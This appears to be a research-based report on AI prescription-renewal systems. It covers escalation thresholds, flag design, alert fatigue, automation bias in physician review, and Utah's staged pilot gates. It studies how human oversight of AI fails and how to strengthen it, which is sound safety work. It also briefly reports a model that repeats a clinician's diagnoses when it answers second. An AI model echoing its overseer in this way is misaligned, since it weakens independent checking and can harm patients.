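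A well-calibrated model may also fail to show which cases a physician should review. If 96% of renewal requests are suitable, a model that reports 96% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the suitable requests from the unsuitable ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a similar problem. Its two models were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single number removed most of the calibration error. But skipping the questions with the lowest confidence scores helped substantially only for the more accurate model.

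Average figures can also hide poor performance in particular groups. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, a model with a small overall calibration error can be so badly calibrated for rare conditions that abstaining does patients with those conditions more harm than good. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans, notes that a rule tuned on one population can fail in another where the conditions are more or less common. A threshold that works for healthy 40-year-olds on one blood-pressure tablet may be wrong for 80-year-olds who take nine medicines.

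Asking the same model several times is a weak check, because it can make the same mistake each time. Wang and colleagues had a small open model answer each question from a US medical licensing exam eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but 100 of these (13.4%) were answered wrongly. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. They then had the model search for evidence against its own answer and answer again. It abandoned wrong unanimous answers more often than correct ones, but it kept most of the wrong ones. Larger models would make fewer mistakes, though they could still repeat the ones they make.

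A company can set its threshold without trusting the model's confidence as a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way:

1. Run the system on cases for which the right decision is known.
2. Count the errors among the cases that it would complete at each possible threshold.
3. Calculate a cautious upper estimate of each error rate, to allow for luck.
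4. Choose the threshold that completes the most cases while keeping this estimate below a fixed limit.

Wang and colleagues used a similar method with an error limit of 15%. On the questions with unanimous answers, their system answered 55% and got 9% of those wrong. A renewal system would need a much lower limit, and therefore many more test cases. To be 95% confident that residual error is below 0.5%, a company would need about 600 completed cases with no errors. Even then, the guarantee applies only if new patients resemble those in the test.

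### Information the system doesn't have

No threshold helps if the system lacks the fact that makes a renewal unsafe. Researchers discussing the Utah pilot in JAMA Internal Medicine wrote: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

Missing tests are the easiest gap to deal with because the system can detect that a result is missing. Suppose the system escalates a lisinopril request if the patient's potassium is above 5.5. If the record contains no potassium result, the renewal goes ahead. Programmers can avoid this by having the system renew only if it finds a result from the past year that is 5.5 or lower. Penn Medicine's protocols already work this way.

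Applying such rules to every medicine would flood physicians with requests. At the Mayo Clinic, more than half of the requests for blood-pressure medicines failed at least one check. The system should flag a missing test result when an abnormal result would change the decision and is likely enough, given the possible harm, to justify the review and the delay. A patient with kidney disease who takes lisinopril and hasn't had a blood test for two years clearly meets both conditions.

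When a renewal is flagged because a test is missing, the flag can go first to someone who can arrange the test. At Penn Medicine, nurses and medical assistants do this. A physician who sees the same incomplete record can't judge the renewal much better than the system can, so a review before the test is done achieves little.

Language models are not good at noticing by themselves when key facts are missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed such facts from medical exam questions and measured how uncertain a range of models became. Removing the facts affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. This suggests using fixed rules to check that the necessary facts are there, and always giving the model the option "send this to a physician".

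Forgotten symptoms are harder to detect, because nothing in the record looks incomplete. A patient on clopidogrel may not think black stools are worth mentioning, although they can be a sign of internal bleeding. Specific questions help, such as those the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed for clot-preventing medicines, which name signs including unusual bruising, blood in the urine and prolonged bleeding from small injuries. A patient is more likely to recognise one of these signs than to think of it when asked about side effects in general.

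Patients may also give false answers, for instance because they fear losing access to the medicine or want to avoid a fee. Doctronic lists its video visits at $39, and if patients had to pay this whenever the system flagged them, some would learn which answers to avoid. The system can check some answers against other data. If a patient claims to take a tablet every day but has collected only 30 in the past 90 days, the answer conflicts with the dispensing record, and Doctronic's proposal treats conflicting information as a reason to escalate. This check cannot catch false answers that match the record.

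A company can't tell from its flags how many cases like these it misses. To find out, it would have to randomly sample unflagged requests, get those patients' full records, and perhaps call the patients or arrange blood tests.

### What a flag should contain

A good flag shows the physician what is wrong and how soon it matters, and keeps the patient safe in the meantime. In an invented example, a patient asks to renew lisinopril, and the dispensing record shows that another doctor recently prescribed spironolactone.

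| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Lisinopril and newly started spironolactone can both raise potassium |
| Evidence | Pharmacy supplied spironolactone 25 mg on 3 November; last potassium result is 14 months old (links to both entries) |
| Urgency | Needs a blood test this week; patient reports no weakness or palpitations |
| Recipient | Dr Novak, the patient's usual physician |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. tomorrow, after which the flag goes to the physician on call |
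| Plan for the patient | Nine tablets left, so treatment will not lapse before the deadline; patient has a list of symptoms that need urgent care |

Showing the evidence for a flag saves the physician from searching the chart again and lets the physician notice if the system has misread something. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks patients' medicines in Britain's National Health Service. The tool's instructions require the model to support every claim with specific events, dates and values from the record.

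If a flag doesn't name a recipient, it's possible that no one will act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Physicians overrode 59.6% of them, and a common theme in their written comments was that another physician should deal with the problem. That may have been right in some cases, but a dismissed alert doesn't automatically go to the other physician.

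The deadline matters because delay is one of the drawbacks of escalating a case. Doctronic's proposal promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases, but its section on escalation sets no time limit for other cases. If the system can't verify a patient's identity or prescription label, the patient doesn't reach a physician. The system says it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. This is reasonable protection against fraud, but a patient with a smudged label and two apixaban tablets left needs a faster answer.

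The safe plan for a patient waiting for a physician's review depends on the medicine and the reason for the flag. If a test is overdue, a short supply can often cover the wait, such as the emergency supply that Utah pharmacists may already give. If a patient on apixaban reports signs of bleeding, automatically extending the supply could be dangerous, but so could telling the patient to stop taking it. That patient needs to speak to a clinician the same day. Good plans also reduce the harm of delay, so the decision rule can escalate more doubtful cases.

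### Alert overload

Physicians who receive too many unnecessary flags may stop reading them carefully. The best evidence comes from prescribing alerts, the on-screen warnings clinicians see when they order a medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results for drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of them.

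Physicians are often right to override an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked 382 medication alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen medicines whose alerts physicians often override, so the share of relevant alerts overall was probably higher. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers usually agreed with overrides of allergy alerts, but that their verdicts on overrides of interaction alerts ranged from none appropriate in one study to most appropriate in others.

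*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm. It is less clear how often this injures patients, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined clinical outcomes.

These figures don't apply directly to escalated renewals, because a prescribing alert interrupts someone who has already decided what to order, while an escalated request waits until a physician decides. Still, a physician with a long queue can approve each request with a click, which has much the same effect as overriding an alert.

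The number of flags each physician receives matters, as does the share that are justified. A primary care physician who gets 25 renewal requests a day would see seven flags under the strict setting in the example and about four under the loose one, and either seems manageable. But if a company has one physician covering 1,000 requests a day, the strict setting produces 280 flags and more than 23 hours of work. That physician would have to rush the reviews or leave patients waiting.

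Clinics have tried to reduce unnecessary alerts by limiting them to more serious interactions and by taking the patient's test results into account. One of the most common reasons for overriding an alert is that the patient has tolerated the medicine before, which is true of most people who ask for a renewal. For renewals, a system could therefore flag an interaction only if one of the medicines is new, a dose has changed, or a relevant test is overdue. The last condition is necessary because some harms, such as declining kidney function, build up slowly in patients who seem to tolerate the combination well.

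A company can track how often each rule's flags turn out to be justified, and loosen or remove rules whose flags rarely are. The minimum acceptable rate of justified flags should depend on the potential harm. A flag for possible bleeding on a blood thinner can be worth a physician's time even if only one in 50 is justified, but an antihistamine flag with the same record probably isn't.

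## What a physician's review catches and misses

A system that escalates the right cases protects patients only if the physician who receives them makes better decisions than the system would. Companies and regulators often assume the physician will when they describe a product as having a "human in the loop". *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that official guidance regularly asks for such oversight but seldom specifies when a person should check the AI's work or how a hospital can find out whether the checking helps.

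### Three kinds of review

"Human in the loop" can mean that a physician approves every case before release, checks cases afterwards, or handles only the cases that the system escalates. In an invented example, patients send 100,000 renewal requests, including 500 unsuitable ones that the AI would approve if it decided every case itself. Physicians catch 60% of the unsuitable requests they review. If the system escalates cases, it sends physicians 20,000 requests, including 350 of the 500.

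| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Errors stopped before release | Errors found after release | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 100,000 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Later check of every case | 100,000 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| Later check of a random 10% | 10,000 | 0 | 30 | 500 |
| Escalated cases only | 20,000 | 210 | 0 | 290 |

Approving every case before release prevents the most errors, but 200 unsuitable renewals still go out. The number depends on the reviewer as much as on the AI:

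errors that reach patients = errors by the AI × (1 − share that the reviewer catches)

Suppose the company improves its AI so that it makes 250 errors instead of 500. If physicians then trust it more and catch only 20% of those errors, 200 still reach patients.

A retrospective review can't stop a renewal that has already gone out, though it may limit the harm. A physician who checks a lisinopril renewal the same evening can usually cancel it before it injures anyone, but a patient who is bleeding on apixaban may not be able to wait a day. Later patients benefit more. If 20 of the 30 errors in the sample come from one faulty rule, the company can fix it for everyone.

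Physicians who see only escalated cases have far less to read, and a larger share of the requests they read contain errors (1.75% instead of 0.5%), which may help them stay alert. But they never see the 150 errors that the system didn't flag.

Physician review also stops some suitable renewals. If physicians review every case and wrongly block 1% of the 99,500 suitable requests, 995 patients wait unnecessarily so that 300 others avoid an unsuitable renewal. The drug-reference app publisher epocrates says physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, because clinicians can be unreliable at judging when to trust a model.

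### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. A conscientious physician can show it too, because checking an AI system encourages it.

One reason physicians miss errors in AI-written notes is that the errors are rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from such notes. Clinicians found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations and that 44% of these, or about one in every 155 sentences overall, could affect diagnosis or treatment. A physician who checks every sentence all morning and finds no errors has less and less reason to keep checking.

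A language model's wrong sentences read as smoothly as its correct ones. An unsure colleague may leave a blank or a question mark in the note, but a model usually fills in the blank.

Effort can also affect what a review catches. A physician can approve a renewal with one click, while refusing it may mean opening the chart, ordering a test and contacting the patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

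Careful checking can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. A busy clinic that adopted the tool to save time therefore has a reason to tolerate quick reviews.

### Experiments with wrong AI output

The experiment closest to routine clinic work is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the 20,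 and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

In the renewal example, a reviewer who caught one third of the 500 errors would miss 333. However, four planted errors are a small sample. Nobody wrote replies without AI either, so the simulation doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made by themselves.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. As NEJM Clinician describes it, the physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants used the model. According to Amoei and colleagues, physicians given wrong recommendations were 14 to 18 percentage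 points less accurate. Part of that gap may exist because good advice helped the other group, since no group worked without AI. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

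These experiments don't prove that advice from a machine is more persuasive than advice from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A physician who signs off a nurse's wrong recommendation may be making the same kind of mistake.

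Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with help from an AI tool that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, as they usually do when approving a renewal.

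The physicians in that study could compare the AI's answer with a picture of the skin. Biro's participants may have had a harder task, because physicians can need information from elsewhere in the chart to spot an error in a reply. If this explains the difference, a physician reviewing a renewal will catch a wrong dose more easily than an overdue blood test, unless the screen shows the date of the last test.

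Experience with a faulty system doesn't necessarily correct the bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the physicians saw each outcome immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but they still rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest.

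The task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so trusting it was understandable. But a physician who reviews renewals gets less feedback than these participants did, because the patient's next blood test may be months away and the result may go to a different doctor.

Errors of this kind also occur in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners. It also cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors.

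Evidence from live use is more encouraging about how much clinicians edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI's drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians frequently correct details such as medication doses in notes drafted by AI scribes. Neither finding shows what share of errors clinicians catch, because a physician can rewrite half a message and still leave the error in.

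One figure suggests that review can work very well. *For the record*, a review article on AI scribes and similar tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors were common, and a garbled word is easy to see. An unsuitable renewal is harder to spot because the order can look normal.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely makes the decision alone may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can become cancer (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In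 the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics doubt that lost skill explains the drop. The patients differed before and after, and although the researchers adjusted for some differences, Zhou suspects others remained. The study also didn't report how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre España that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill.

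van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept that skills are changing but don't consider this harmful in itself. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities that clinicians need when the AI fails. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

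Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to renewals. Finding an adenoma takes sustained attention to a moving image, while judging a renewal depends mostly on knowledge of the medicine and the patient. Physicians who stop handling renewals still use that knowledge when they prescribe and see patients. Many physicians delegated renewals to nurses and pharmacists long before language models existed.

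A closer parallel is a group of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that when they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A clinic that automates renewals for ten years could find during an outage that nobody remembers which tests a less common medicine requires. Written protocols would help if somebody keeps them up to date.

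Trainees are a bigger worry than experienced physicians because they may never learn the skill. The same article describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. Young physicians who have seen only finished AI decisions might have the same difficulty with the doubtful requests that an AI system escalates.

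### Ways to improve review

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is the idea with the most direct evidence. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image, while others recorded their own first. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, so they lost some of the benefit of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

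Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no overall advantage in having clinicians give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In their randomised trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), and the researchers planted no errors, so following it usually helped. A safety reviewer, by contrast, has to find the few cases where following the AI would be a mistake.

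If the physician decided first on every renewal, the AI would save no work. A company could instead require this for a random 1 in 20 requests. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* suggests reversing the roles for clinical notes, so that the physician writes and the model checks. This keeps the physician's skill in use but saves less time.

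In a blind second reading, another physician judges the same request without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The experiments on seeing the AI's answer first are a good reason to hide it, but they don't show how many more unsuitable renewals a second reader would catch. The second physician may add little if both have the same incomplete record.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. The company mixes invented unsuitable requests into the queue, makes sure none can reach a pharmacy, and counts how many the reviewer stops. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans. Biro's simulation shows that the method can reveal serious weaknesses, but not that it makes physicians more careful over time. The method also requires more than a handful of cases, because a reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from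 about 30% to more than 80%.

Limiting the number of cases per hour gives reviewers time to check each one but can't ensure that they use it. A physician who reviews 60 requests an hour has one minute for each, which is hardly enough to read the flag, open the test results and check the last visit. The pharmacists in Hurley-Kim and colleagues' study handled about ten an hour. At that rate, approving all 100,000 requests in the example would take 10,000 hours, compared with 1,667 at one a minute. Making refusal easier might also help, for example with a single button that orders the missing test and authorises a short supply. That would address the problem in the annotation experiment, where people left errors alone because correcting them was more work.

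Companies can also track how often each reviewer disagrees with the AI. A reviewer who has approved 5,000 requests without one objection is probably not reading them. The rate is hard to interpret over shorter periods. In the example, a physician who catches 60% of errors would stop about three unsuitable renewals per 1,000 requests, but would have a 5% chance of finding none in any given 1,000. Setting a target for disagreements would be a mistake, because physicians could meet it by rejecting suitable requests at random. Amoei and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a safety signal and sending the case to an independent second clinician.

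### Why agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right

When a physician and an AI system agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often each happens before adopting a system. Clinicians first decide each case without AI, the model is given the same information, and experts score both sets of decisions against a reference standard. The table shows Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical results for 1,000 cases.

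| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Clinician wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The actual rate is about twice that, so each is less useful as a check on the other than its accuracy suggests. For a yes-or-no decision such as a renewal, they agree in 86% of cases, and both are wrong in about one in 57 of those cases.

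Now suppose that the clinicians see the model's answer first and accept two thirds of the errors they would otherwise have caught, the same share that physicians missed in Biro's simulation. Agreement rises from 86% to 90%, but shared errors rise from 1.5% to 5.5%. Agreement would also rise if clinicians corrected their own errors by adopting the model's answer, so a higher agreement rate doesn't show whether seeing the answer first made them more or less accurate.

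The clinician's view can also influence the AI, so a physician who asks for a second opinion may get their own opinion repeated. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. But in a later check of 58 cases, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

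A physician and an AI can both get a case wrong without either influencing the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues give the example of breast tumours that both radiologists and AI struggle to find on a mammogram. They also cite a classic experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

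When the AI and the reviewing physician make the same mistake on a renewal, the most likely cause is missing information. If nobody has tested the potassium of a patient on lisinopril, the AI and ten physicians with the same record can all wrongly agree to renew the prescription.

If the agreement rate rises during a pilot, the AI may have improved, or the physicians may have stopped looking closely. The rates that Utah collects have the same ambiguity. Planting deliberate errors among the cases can help to distinguish the two explanations, because a careful reviewer will keep catching them however good the AI becomes.

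## What a stage is, and when it should end

A rising agreement rate is a poor reason to reduce supervision, because physicians may simply have stopped checking. Staged adoption needs rules about what evidence would be enough, and somebody has to write them before the first patient uses the system. During a stage, the system's tasks, patients and supervision stay the same. A gate is the test that the system must pass before any of these change. For a renewal system, a complete plan for one stage has six parts:

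- a fixed scope, such as 20 blood-pressure medicines for adults at three clinics
- fixed supervision, such as a physician's approval of every renewal before release
- measures chosen in advance, such as the share of renewals that an independent reviewer with the full chart judges unsafe
- a gate, with a pass mark, a minimum number of cases and a decision-maker other than the company
- a rule for stopping, such as an immediate pause if the system renews a medicine outside its formulary
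- a way back to closer supervision

A company can easily promise to return to physician review if it needs to, but keeping that option available is hard. If it sends out 10,000 autonomous renewals a month and has to go back to reviewing each one, at five minutes per review, it needs 833 hours of physicians' time a month. That is the work of about five full-time physicians, whom it may no longer employ. Without them, it can only keep running a system it has doubts about or leave patients without renewals.

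Many pilots have no gate. A hospital may try a summary tool for six months and keep it because the staff like it, without having decided what result would make it stop using the tool. If demand or server capacity sets the pace of a gradual rollout, safety results affect it only when something goes badly wrong, even though the number of users grows in steps and the rollout can look like staging.

In silent testing, the AI decides real cases but nobody acts on its decisions. This is a good step before the first stage because it can't harm patients. Physicians also decide without seeing the AI's answer, which makes comparing their decisions with the AI's fairer. But silent testing can't show how physicians behave once they rely on the system. It also works poorly for chatbots, because what a patient reports depends on what the chatbot asks.

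The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the state's own checks before launch. Outside reviewers assess the proposal, and the company provides a demonstration version that the office can "red-team", or try to make fail. If the product includes generative AI, the company also lists the test cases from its own red-teaming.

### How many things should change at once

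A stage can widen along at least five dimensions.

| Dimension | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing an unchanged prescription | Diagnosing and choosing a treatment |
| Medicines | Antihistamines | Blood thinners |
| Patients | Healthy adults on one medicine | 80-year-olds on nine medicines |
| Autonomy | A physician approves every case | A physician checks a sample afterwards |
| Sites | One clinic | A whole state |

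A bad result is hard to interpret when several things change at once. If a company adds blood thinners, opens at ten more clinics and drops pre-release review in the same month, and unsafe renewals then double, it won't know which change to reverse.

Testing each change separately is not always enough, because changes can interact. In an invented example, the AI wrongly approves 25 of every 10,000 renewals of familiar medicines. Physicians stop 15, so 10 reach patients. With blood thinners, the AI wrongly approves 100 of every 10,000, but physicians are more careful and stop 85, so 15 reach patients. Adding blood thinners under physician approval looks like a small change, since 15 unsafe renewals per 10,000 reach patients instead of 10. Dropping approval for the familiar medicines also looks small, since the number rises from 10 to 25. But if the company then drops approval for blood thinners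 too, all 100 unsafe renewals per 10,000 reach patients.

A system should therefore qualify for autonomy separately for each group of medicines with similar risks. A newly added medicine should start under pre-release review even if the rest of the formulary no longer needs that review.

Changing only one thing at a time would be slow, and patients who could have used the service would wait longer for it. Some changes can be made in the same stage. While physicians still approve every renewal, a company could add antihistamines and a second clinic together, then compare results by medicine and by clinic. Different clinics could also test different changes in parallel. Autonomy should change alone, because removing the physician's approval lets more errors through and makes them harder to notice.

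### Utah's phases

Utah law requires each agreement to limit who can use the product, how many people can use it and where, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains. A first test can last up to 12 months, and the state may grant two extensions of the same length.

Schedule B of Doctronic's October 2025 agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defines the phases. In phase one, physicians review every AI decision for the first 250 patients before any renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

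Published accounts differ on what the number 250 refers to. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives 250 patients, as the contract does, while Drug Topics gives 250 requests. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, give 250 renewals in each drug class.

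The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once it has 250 filled prescriptions and the office approves. The change doesn't fully explain the earlier accounts, because the contract counts patients rather than prescriptions, and Medical Economics was already reporting a threshold for each class in January. Perhaps Doctronic planned to advance each group separately before the state required it.

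It matters whether the threshold of 250 counts patients, prescriptions or requests. If each patient renews three medicines, 250 prescriptions come from about 83 people. If the AI recommends renewal in 72% of cases, as TechTarget reports from early data, it must process about 350 requests to recommend 250 renewals. If only those recommended renewals count towards the 250, a company that escalates less will reach the threshold sooner, although the office says that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

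Counting by group is a clear improvement, because a good record with statins no longer qualifies the system to handle blood thinners. Whether it goes far enough depends on the groups, which the office doesn't define in its answers. The contract's formulary has at least nine classes, so using those as the groups would require at least 2,250 prescriptions in all. But the class for inflammation and pain includes the antihistamine cetirizine as well as prednisone and ketorolac. If that class is one group, 250 cetirizine renewals could move all three medicines into phase two. Requiring a minimum number of renewals for each higher-risk medicine would prevent this.

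Accounts of the later phases also differ. Dinsmore describes a direct move from the first 250 renewals to random sampling of about 10%. The contract includes a phase between these two in which every renewal is reviewed retrospectively. In its April letter to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed that a clinician must check each of those renewals "soon after" the AI issues it. Neither the contract nor the letter sets a deadline in hours or days. The letter also specifies that the phase-three sample will be random, which the contract does not.

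The original agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves requests and how often orders reach the pharmacy. Its biggest gap is that it sets no pass marks for these measures, so 250 patients is just a minimum sample size. The department's letter also requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the judgement to officials.

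Under Legion's agreement for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement between the AI and physicians on the first 250 requests, then more than 99% on the next 1,000.

Nolla Health's AI has the harder task of diagnosing acne in adults and prescribing creams and gels for it, though not for severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

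The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a different schedule for pilots of this type: approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. These may be minimums that Nolla exceeds by reviewing more often, but that wouldn't explain why ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one physician. The office also wants at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before a company can apply for the second stage. A stage of 100 patients could supply that many cases only if most patients received several prescriptions.

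| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before release | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Pass mark | None | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (general rule) |
| Physician reviews afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients, daily |
| Pass mark | None | Over 99% agreement | Not reported |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% monthly | Monthly | Weekly |

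Pilots that diagnose and treat also have the clearest rule for returning to an earlier phase. The company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians review every case again. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it doesn't list any events that would automatically trigger a return to an earlier phase.

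Utah's gates control how quickly each product gains autonomy, but apparently not when AI may take on harder tasks. The office says renewals came first because the task is narrow and its safety question is easy to state. It lists no requirement that renewals succeed before a company can test diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare reported earlier in 2026 that Doctronic was still in its first phase, and Nolla's pilot began that autumn.

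### What a clean record proves

A stage can end without a single serious event even though the system is dangerous. If each case independently has a chance p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is very close to 3 ÷ n.

| Cases without a serious event | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
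| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

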